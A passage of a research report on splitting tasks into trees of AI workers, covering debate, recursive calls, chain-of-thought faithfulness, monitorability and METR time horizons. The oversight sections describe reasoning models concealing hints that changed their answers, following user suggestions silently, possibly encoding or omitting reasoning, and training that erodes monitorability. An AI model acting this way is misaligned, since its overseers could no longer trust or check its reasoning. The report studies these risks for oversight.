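Suppose the window is 4,000 tokens, the question and overhead take 300, each message takes 500, g₀ is 1,000 and κ is 4. A worker that reads nothing has 3,700 tokens for thinking and reaches 99% of its ceiling. A worker that reads five messages has 1,200 left and reaches 67%. If the ceiling without messages is 60%, the messages have to raise it to more than 88% to be worth reading. In a window of 20,000 tokens, both workers are practically at their ceilings, so even a slightly useful message is worth reading.

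Nguyen and colleagues tested five open, non-reasoning models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Voting without any messages matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. Voting led by an average of 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point once the window reached 6,000.

The root worker of a decomposition tree faces the same trade-off, but the messages it receives answer different subquestions and may contain facts it couldn't otherwise get. They can therefore raise its ceiling far more than a second opinion on the same question would. Reasoning models need more room to think, so g₀ is probably larger for them, and long reports from lower nodes would start to cause harm at larger window sizes. But current windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a few short answers will rarely leave too little room for reasoning.

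### Why strong workers need a check

Reading another worker's answer can correct a mistake or introduce one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a round of messages with two constant probabilities: a wrong worker becomes right with probability a, and a right worker becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the workers is right beforehand, the round changes that share by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only when p is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A team that starts at 60% improves to 66%, but one that starts at 80% drops to 78%. The better workers lose because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

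This suggests one way reasoning training could reduce the value of communication. If training raised p from 60% to 80% and left a and b unchanged, the same exchange would go from helpful to harmful. Training might well change a and b too, for instance by making workers less likely to abandon a right answer.

A reliable check raises the threshold. Suppose a program tests every change of answer and accepts 90% of the good changes but only 10% of the bad ones. The threshold rises from 75% to about 96%, and the team that starts at 80% now improves to almost 85%. In the tram tree, a program can check the timetable node this way but not the question of which risk is largest, so a second worker who reviews the root answer could make it worse.

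The direct evidence for this benefit is weak. In an exploratory test on 80 Python problems where a program checked the answers, workers who debated scored 8.7 points higher than workers who received unrelated messages, but the uncertainty interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8 points. A fair comparison would also have to give the single chain the checking program so it could test its own answers.

### Inputs longer than one context

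The whole question fit easily in Tran and Kiela's single call. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab looked at inputs of up to 11 million tokens, which no model they used could read at once. Their system stores the input outside the model's context, as a variable in a Python session, and gives the root worker only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it.

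The root worker then writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces. The code can call a model on each piece, so a loop of a few lines can create hundreds of leaf nodes. Their answers stay in the session as variables, and the root worker receives only shortened printouts. It can revise its code when something goes wrong, and it returns text or the contents of a variable as the root answer. This arrangement doesn't require the input to fit in one context, as Yang and colleagues' theorems on recursion did.

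In the main tests, GPT-5 was the root worker and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subquestions. Both are reasoning models. The table compares GPT-5 alone, GPT-5 with the Python session but no calls to other models, and the full system with one level of calls. The amounts in brackets are average costs per question.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Python only | Python and model calls |
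|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24% ($0.13) | 58% ($0.18) | 62% ($0.11) |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0% | 88% ($0.44) | 91% ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44% ($0.14) | 36% ($0.37) | 56% ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1% ($0.16) | 44% ($0.69) | 58% ($0.33) |

Zhang and colleagues reported costs but didn't hold them equal, and the cheaper model answered the subquestions. The average cost also doesn't show how widely costs varied between runs. A few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer were very expensive.

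GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents didn't fit in its context of 272,000 tokens. Python access accounted for nearly all of the improvement on these questions and on the questions about code. OpenCode, a program that lets a model work on files, scored 94% on the research questions and 64% on the code questions when it had the input in a file. A reasoning model that can search a long text and open the relevant parts may not need a tree to read it.

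### Parts that separate cleanly

Both OOLONG tasks use a long list of questions that fits in GPT-5's context, but the model has to use almost every line. In OOLONG, the model classifies each question by type and then combines the results, for example by counting them. OOLONG-Pairs asks for pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. GPT-5 alone gave almost no correct pairs.

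These tasks suit a tree because a worker can label each entry without seeing the others, and the labels keep all the information needed for the final count. A program can then do the counting or pairing exactly. Keyword search isn't enough to label the entries because a question's type depends on its meaning. Compared with Python alone, adding calls to other models raised the score by 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs.

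By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, OOLONG-Pairs supports the tree more strongly than OOLONG does. On OOLONG-Pairs, the version without model calls had the same Python session and cost twice as much on average, yet it did worse. On OOLONG, the version with model calls cost slightly more, so that result narrowly fails the rule. Both results need caution because OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions and OOLONG has 50, and because a dollar buys more tokens from GPT-5-mini than from GPT-5.

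Adding more levels to the tree helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score reached 76% when calls could nest three levels deep. But Qwen3-Coder, a large non-reasoning coding model, dropped from 48% on OOLONG with one level of calls to 26% with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors in its code, which did more damage when the workers below also had to write programs. The two models differ in too many ways to credit the difference to reasoning training, but a tree with several levels needs a worker that can reliably split a task and combine the answers.

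### Recursive calls on LongCoT-mini

Zhang and colleagues also tried their system on LongCoT-mini, part of the LongCoT benchmark of long problems with manageable steps. These problems are hard because the reasoning is long, so they are a closer test of whether a tree can replace a long chain. They used GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, in three ways: alone, with Python and recursive calls, and with Python, recursive calls and hints on how to split the problems.

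| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With recursive calls | With recursive calls and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

The overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but results varied sharply by subject. Without hints, the recursive system did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics and computer science, but with hints it did better in every subject. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 often split these problems badly when it had to choose how, though the results don't separate bad splits from other mistakes in using the system. The large gains in logic and chess may come more from Python than from the tree, since a short program can search chess moves or test combinations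 of logical conditions.

The results table has no score for GPT-5.2 with the hints but without recursive calls. The hints added 15 points to the recursive system, more than the 12 points from Python and recursive calls combined. A single chain might gain as much from being told how to divide the problem, because it could work through the same parts in order. The table also gives no costs, so the recursive system may have scored higher partly because it spent more. Measuring what the separate nodes contribute would require giving GPT-5.2 the same hints, the same Python session and at least the same budget, and having it solve every part in one chain.

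## What an overseer can check inside a long-reasoning node

Decomposition trees were meant to make answers more accurate and easier to check. A single chain of reasoning may be harder to check than a tree, even when it gets more answers right.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-step task, a worker that can reason at length does better with 100-step nodes than with 10-step nodes. The tree then contains 10 written subanswers instead of 100, so fewer hand-offs can go wrong, but each subanswer rests on ten times as many steps.

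An overseer (a person or model that checks the work) can compare a subanswer with the node's input, redoing the work if necessary, or read the worker's written reasoning. Redoing the work gets harder as nodes grow. Someone who can reliably redo ten steps in a sitting, but not 100, can check ten-step nodes one at a time but can't check a 100-step node this way. This limit hardly mattered with GPT-3, which usually failed on long calculations well before a person would. A reasoning model may handle nodes that are too long for a person to redo. The overseer then has to rely on the written reasoning, which helps only if it reflects how the worker reached its answer.

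### Checking a summary without reading the book

In the book-summary tree, Wu and colleagues had people judge each node's summary only against the text the model had received for that node. This text was a passage of the book for a leaf and a set of summaries for a higher node. It had to fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once, so checking a node took a few pages of reading, although the books averaged over 100,000 words. Choosing the better of two summaries was about three times as fast as writing one.

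A summary can pass this check and still be wrong about the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. An overseer with the same passage could easily have accepted the summary. A node containing the whole chapter would probably have avoided the mistake, so larger nodes can also prevent errors that a local check would miss.

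GPT-3 wrote these summaries directly, so there was no intermediate reasoning for anyone to read.

### Three ways to write out the reasoning

Written reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question makes the reasoning more faithful. They used a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which was not a reasoning model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues illustrate their three methods with the question of whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch:

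- In *chain of thought*, the model reasons in one call. It writes that Scooby-Doo is about the size of a Great Dane and that a pouch is about the size of a small pillowcase, and concludes that he wouldn't fit.
- In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model also uses one call, but writes its reasoning as subquestions and answers. It asks what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is.
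- In *factored decomposition*, each subquestion goes to a separate call that doesn't see the original question. A last call receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers. This is a small decomposition tree.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how much the final answer depended on the written reasoning. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer immediately. If it already gave its final answer, the remaining steps probably mattered little. The truncation score combines the results from every cut-off point, and a score of 0 would mean the model always gave the same answer without any reasoning.

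The corruption test measured how often the final answer changed when a mistake was put into one step and the model rewrote everything after it. Another test checked whether the model would follow a wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the correct answer is…") without mentioning it. None of the observed reasoning mentioned the suggestion, so any loss of accuracy was a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

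| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

These figures are averages over 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. When the model answered directly, with worked examples in the prompt, it was right 79.7% of the time. Factored decomposition therefore lost two thirds of the accuracy gained by chain of thought.

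The middle column helps separate the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of answering them in separate contexts. Writing subquestions accounted for most of the increased sensitivity to planted mistakes, but it barely changed the truncation score and made the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Answering them in separate contexts nearly doubled the truncation score and cut the loss caused by a wrong suggestion from 29.1 points to 9.2.

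Suppose the user suggests that Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo pouch. A model that does everything in one call receives the suggestion before it writes the size of the pouch, and may write a size that supports it. A separate worker that receives only the question "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" doesn't have the suggestion in its input. The calls that write the subquestions and the final answer still do, which probably explains the remaining loss of nine points.

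The advantage depended on the kind of bias. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues made A the right answer in every worked example, none of the three methods lost more than three points. They also tested only one model, which sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

The higher the score on the corruption test, the more the root answer depends on its subanswers. This makes checking the subanswers more useful, but it also means their errors do more damage. If a planted mistake changes the final answer a third of the time, an accidental one can too.

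### Hints that reasoning models leave out

The best-known test of faithfulness in reasoning models is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training that rewarded correct outcomes raised the rate only modestly before it levelled off.

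Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints, which all pointed to wrong answers, included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it changed their answer, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

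R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and the judge used a broader definition of mentioning a hint. Classifying the same responses with a different method gave an average of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The exact rates therefore depend heavily on the wording of the hints and the method of judging the chains, but both studies found that R1 often left out something that had changed its answer.

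How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

A subquestion can also contain a hint. If the root worker in the tram example writes "Confirm that the timetable leaves about 14 weeks of slack", the construction worker may adopt the number and write a calculation that leads to it. Separate contexts protect a worker from a suggestion in the original question only if nobody copies it into the subquestion.

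### Whether longer reasoning is easier to monitor

An overseer may not need a complete account of how the model reached its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to use what it can see to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint or cheated on a test. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a monitor that can't read French can't use a chain of thought in French, even a faithful one.

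They score it as

monitorability = (share of real cases caught) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases where the model used a hint and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

Some of their tests resemble the work inside a node. Experts listed the few valid ways to solve a mathematics or physics problem. When the model answered correctly, the monitor looked for evidence that the model had used one of them. Across all the tests, monitorability generally rose when a model reasoned for longer. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. The main monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, so these results don't show how well a person would do.

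Chen and colleagues found that chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, and Young found no consistent relationship between length and disclosure. These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. Chen and colleagues compared different chains from the same model, and a harder question may make a chain longer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young compared the typical chain length of different models. Guan and colleagues changed how much reasoning each model did, which is closest to the choice a tree's designer makes.

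More reasoning may help an overseer because a model can do only a limited amount of work without writing. It can pick a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, but much of the work in a long calculation has to appear in the chain of thought in some form, though not necessarily a readable one. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that a model may write its reasoning in an illegible or encoded form, or not write it down at all.

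The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitorability rose early in two large training runs and then changed little, but notes that these are only two data points. *RFEval* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, because it can reward a right answer even when the reasoning is incoherent. The two studies measured different properties, so both findings could be true.

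*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Training for a task encourages reasoning that helps the model earn a reward, so details that only a monitor would use may be lost. Further training largely restored monitorability in models where earlier training had damaged it, and improved it in undamaged models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

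### What readers miss

People can misunderstand a chain of thought even when every sentence is clear. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took chains that two reasoning models had written for simple mathematics problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence to see whether it changed. Then 80 people with university degrees tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

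In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Levy and colleagues found that removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", but removing the sentence that stated the distance did not, a result few readers would expect.

An overseer doesn't need to know this to check that James runs 540 metres a week. The experiment is stronger evidence against using a chain to explain why a model wrote something than against using it to check a calculation. But an overseer who wants to save time by reading only the important steps can't reliably identify them from the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that the text gives a reasonable indication of which steps affected a wrong answer, but hardly any for a right one.

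An overseer can have another model read the reasoning, though a model that reasons well is not necessarily good at checking. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) finds that early reasoning models such as o1-mini were no better than ordinary models at finding errors in long chains. They were generally worse at criticising their own chains than those of other reasoning models. In later tests by OpenAI, however, more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when allowed to think for longer.

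Omissions are hard for both people and models to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and six AI models looked for errors in reasoning about images, and missing steps were the hardest to detect. Unlike a contradiction, an omission leaves nothing in the text for the reader to point at. If the construction worker overlooks the test runs in the tram timetable, the written calculation can look complete and contain no wrong sums. The judges in Ought's claim trees had the same difficulty when key evidence was missing.

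### No repetition of the 2023 comparison

No one seems to have published a repeat of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' comparison that uses reasoning models as the workers, so it is unknown whether separate contexts still make the written reasoning more faithful and, if so, how much they reduce accuracy.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version of the corruption test for single long chains, in which researchers insert either a mistaken step or an explicit change of mind and then have the model continue. But a reasoning model's response to a planted mistake is harder to interpret, because the model can recover from it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reached the right answer after researchers inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into their reasoning.

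In the 2023 test, an unchanged answer counted as evidence that the model had not used its written reasoning. A reasoning model may instead have corrected the mistake. If it did so without writing the correction down, the written reasoning would still be an inaccurate record of the work, even though the model had used it. Repeating the comparison would require distinguishing these cases and testing the written reasoning inside each node separately from the subanswers passed between nodes.

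### The reasoning behind a subanswer

Even if a tree did better in such a comparison, its written subanswers might not reflect the work behind them. In 2023, the workers answered subquestions directly, so their short answers were all the reasoning they wrote. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers the same subquestion. The root answer may depend faithfully on the subanswer "two weeks of slack", but that subanswer doesn't show how the worker given the construction subquestion reached it.

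Models often leave information from their reasoning out of their answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 responses in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, such words appeared in the reasoning of 93% of its 819 responses and in none of the answers.

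This count is rough because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons and are more likely to appear in longer texts. The prompts also told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain it. But a worker is in the same position when a subquestion asks only for a number.

Asking the worker follow-up questions helps somewhat. OpenAI tried questions such as whether the model had meaningfully used a hint. Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its reply.

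A tree that keeps only the subanswers could therefore be harder to oversee than a single chain kept in full. Keeping every worker's chain would preserve more evidence, but the overseer would then have to do the long reading that the tree was supposed to avoid.

The tree still controls what each worker sees, which is useful even if the written reasoning is unfaithful. A worker that never receives the user's suggestion can't follow it. A designer can also ask for subanswers that an overseer can check without reading the chain. For example, the worker handling the construction question could return the three durations and the opening date, with the page where each appears. The overseer could then look up all four and redo the sum in a few minutes.

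That would catch a copying error or a bad subtraction. But if the worker had overlooked the test runs, the list would omit them too, and the overseer would have to read the chapter to find them.

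## Comparing model nodes with human nodes

Early work on decomposition trees assumed that a model could do less inside one node than a person could do in ten minutes. Testing this requires tasks that both people and models have attempted, with the people timed. METR, a research non-profit, has built a collection of such tasks, mostly in software. Its results suggest that recent models finish most ten-minute tasks of this kind, but a tree needs workers that almost never fail.

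### Tasks timed on skilled people

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it estimates the length. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do rather than how long the model takes, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

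*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The uncertainty intervals are 1.6 to 6.9 minutes and 32 to 106 minutes, so a ten-minute task is above GPT-4's range and below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Much of the increase came with the first reasoning models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4o at five or six minutes and o1 at about 40.

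Reasoning training doesn't explain all of the growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth partly to better use of tools. GPT-4 wasn't giving direct answers either, because METR tests models as agents that write, run commands and react to the results over many steps.

The increase also looks larger than it was. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for the models with the time it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

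A ten-minute node lies in the middle of that flat stretch. On average, the models did only slightly worse on 25-minute tasks than on 3-minute ones, so the time a person needs is a poor predictor of which of these nodes a model will fail. These were separate tasks, though, and the results might differ for a 25-minute task split into eight parts.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable values above 16 hours.

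METR updated its measurements in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on models' ability to do AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker where the work required judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The judges in Ought's claim trees do work similar to scoring arguments, and so does the root worker in the tram example when it decides which risk is largest.

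Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks should complete more than half of METR tasks of either length. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

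Each of METR's tasks is self-contained and well specified, whereas a worker at a node depends on a subquestion that another worker may have phrased badly. METR also leaves out work that divides trivially into independent pieces, which a tree handles easily. For example, it would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because few of them penalize mistakes. In a tree, a wrong subanswer may spoil every answer above it.

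### From 50% to 99%

If a root answer depends on ten nodes and each succeeds half the time, the whole tree succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Without voting, each node has to succeed about 99% of the time for the root answer to have a 90% chance of being right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks or a different method of analysis could also change the result a lot.

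We can extrapolate from the values METR does publish, but the result depends mostly on the choice of curve. The arithmetic below is this report's own and uses figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On METR's original task set, this model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a similar 50% horizon on the newer set, about 4.9 hours.

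In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which each extra minute of task length brings the same chance of failure. For a task of t minutes and a 50% horizon of h minutes,

success = 0.5^(t/h)

With h = 289, success should fall to 80% at 93 minutes. The measured value was 27 minutes, so Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks more often than it would at a constant failure rate. The same formula gives 99% success at 4.2 minutes, which is probably also too optimistic.

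METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through both measured points when β is about 0.585. The task length at which success is 99% is then h × (1/99)^(1/β), or about 7 seconds.

| Opus 4.5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at ten minutes | Ten such nodes all right |
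|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 98% | 79% |
| Logistic curve | 27 minutes (measured) | 7 seconds | 88% | 27% |

Fitting both points doesn't make the second curve's 99% value reliable. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures distort the whole curve. As a test, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

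Reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 99% horizon on the logistic curve would rise about tenfold, from 7 seconds to 67.

The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 may also overstate how much a designer would gain by shortening the nodes. It rises from 80% success on 27-minute tasks to 95% on two-minute tasks. If tasks in this range are about equally difficult for models, as the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests, the true rise should be much smaller.

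A model may not have a 99% horizon. If it fails 2% of the time even on the shortest tasks, no task is short enough for 99% success. In one alternative, METR capped success at 99.5% however short the task, because some research on human reliability suggests that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. Nobody has measured how reliable models are at this level, but it matters more for a tree than whether the 50% horizon is 5 hours or 12.

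### What ten minutes means for a person

METR rates a task as ten minutes long if the people who succeeded at it typically took ten minutes, so about half of them took longer. If METR's professionals had to stop after ten minutes, their own 50% horizon would be at most ten minutes, almost by definition, and lower if some of them gave wrong answers.

A person also needs a much easier task to be reliable. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts take between one third and three times a task's typical time. If times follow the log-normal distribution METR used, a task must typically take 3.7 minutes for 90% of people to finish it within ten minutes, and 1.6 minutes for 99% to do so.

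That 1.6 minutes falls between the two estimates for Opus 4.5, 7 seconds and 4.2 minutes, so METR's results don't show whether this model or a skilled person with a ten-minute limit is more reliable at the level a tree needs. The human figure is generous because it counts only timeouts as failures, not wrong answers.

METR's task lengths leave out those wrong answers too, because they come from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked a valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. People can fail often even on very short tasks. Epoch AI notes that people got only about 73% right on OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use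 tasks with a median time of 112 seconds.

The comparison also depends on which people are measured. Witkin calls METR's human sample very small and biased. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. If METR's professionals work faster than the volunteers in a typical human tree, a model's advantage over those volunteers is larger than its horizon implies. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know the material, so a tree staffed by such experts would be harder to match.

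### What carries over from trees worked by people

A human worker has ten minutes for both reading and thinking, and some players in Ought's relay spent a whole turn reading the notes. A token limit usually restricts only what a model writes, and the model reads the whole prompt before it produces its first token. So if a human tree failed because nobody had time to read, a model tree may well succeed. But if it failed because no message mentioned the number of digging crews, a model tree would fail in the same way. Human trees are most informative about this second kind of failure, which comes from the question and how somebody split it.

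Evidence about voting among people transfers less well to models. Different people have different knowledge and methods, while several calls to one model use the same weights and may share the same weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of repeated attempts, each by one model at one task. In 83% of the sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone determined the chance of success and attempts were independent.

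On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking GPT-5 again could therefore correct its answers only on the mixed third. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all fail on only 1.6% of tasks.

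METR records only success or failure, so these results don't show whether the failed attempts made the same mistake. But if no attempt succeeds, voting can't select a right answer. Human failures may overlap less, but METR typically has only about four human attempts per task, which is too few to tell.

Although many judges in the claim trees missed the same gaps, their disagreement still carried some information. Ought found that nearly everybody was confident about some of the true claims but saw no such agreement on false ones, so an overseer could have treated disagreement as a warning. Copies of one model might all produce the same wrong answer, which would leave the overseer without that warning.

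Unlike models, people also get tired over a series of nodes. A person has to spend time reading for every new node, so longer nodes suit human trees better. A designer who copies the node size from a human tree may therefore choose a poor size for a model, even if the model and the person are equally good at the work.

### A matched experiment

METR has given people and models the same tasks, but not as parts of a tree. Ought's claim trees had only human judges. A matched experiment would give different kinds of worker the same nodes of a tree.

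A researcher would write the tree in advance, including the subquestions, the source passages and a reference answer for every node. Since no worker would split questions, differences in planning couldn't affect the result. People, a direct-answer model and a reasoning model would all get identical prompts, with the same tools or none. A model whose reasoning can be switched on and off could fill both model roles, which would keep knowledge and size constant. This comparison would test the effect of written reasoning, but not the effect of the training behind it. To test the training, the researcher would need a second model with the same starting point but no reasoning training.

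Nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a minute of human work. A researcher could avoid having to choose a conversion by testing people at several time limits, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and models at several token budgets. This would produce one curve for people and another for models, instead of a single score for each.

The experiment needs two rounds. In the first, every worker above the leaves receives the reference answers for the nodes below, so any mistake arises in that worker's own node. In the second, workers pass up their own answers, and the researcher measures how often the root answer is right. The first round provides all three parts of the per-node error profile. A count of wrong answers is enough for the overall rate, but finding where errors occur requires a separate rate for each node. The nodes should include long calculations, passages with crucial facts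 in footnotes, and comparisons of several subanswers, since reasoning training may help with only some of these. Measuring repetition requires at least two independent attempts at each node, made by different people when the workers are human.

If root accuracy in the second round is lower than the first-round error rates predict, the workers probably handle the actual subanswers worse than the reference ones, for example because the actual ones are ambiguous or leave out details. If root accuracy is higher than predicted, some mistakes didn't matter or a worker higher in the tree corrected them.

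Small differences between workers take many answers to detect. To tell a node error rate of 5% from one of 2%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level, each kind of worker has to give about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.05 − 0.02)²

independent answers. This comes to about 585, and a slightly more careful formula gives 590. At ten minutes each, the human answers alone would take 98 hours, about twice the total working time in Ought's relay.

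The answers also have to be independent, and several answers to the same node are not. If the researcher collected ten answers per node and these had a correlation of 0.1, the researcher would need 1.9 times as many answers, or about 1,120 per kind of worker. METR assumed a correlation of this size in one of its alternative curves, but the correlation in a new tree could be higher. Giving every kind of worker the same nodes would cancel part of this effect, because an unusually difficult node would lower all their scores.

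Comparing root accuracy takes fewer trees but about the same amount of work. If all ten nodes in a tree must be right, node error rates of 5% and 2% give root accuracies of 60% and 82%. Telling these apart takes about 65 trees, or 650 node answers, per kind of worker.

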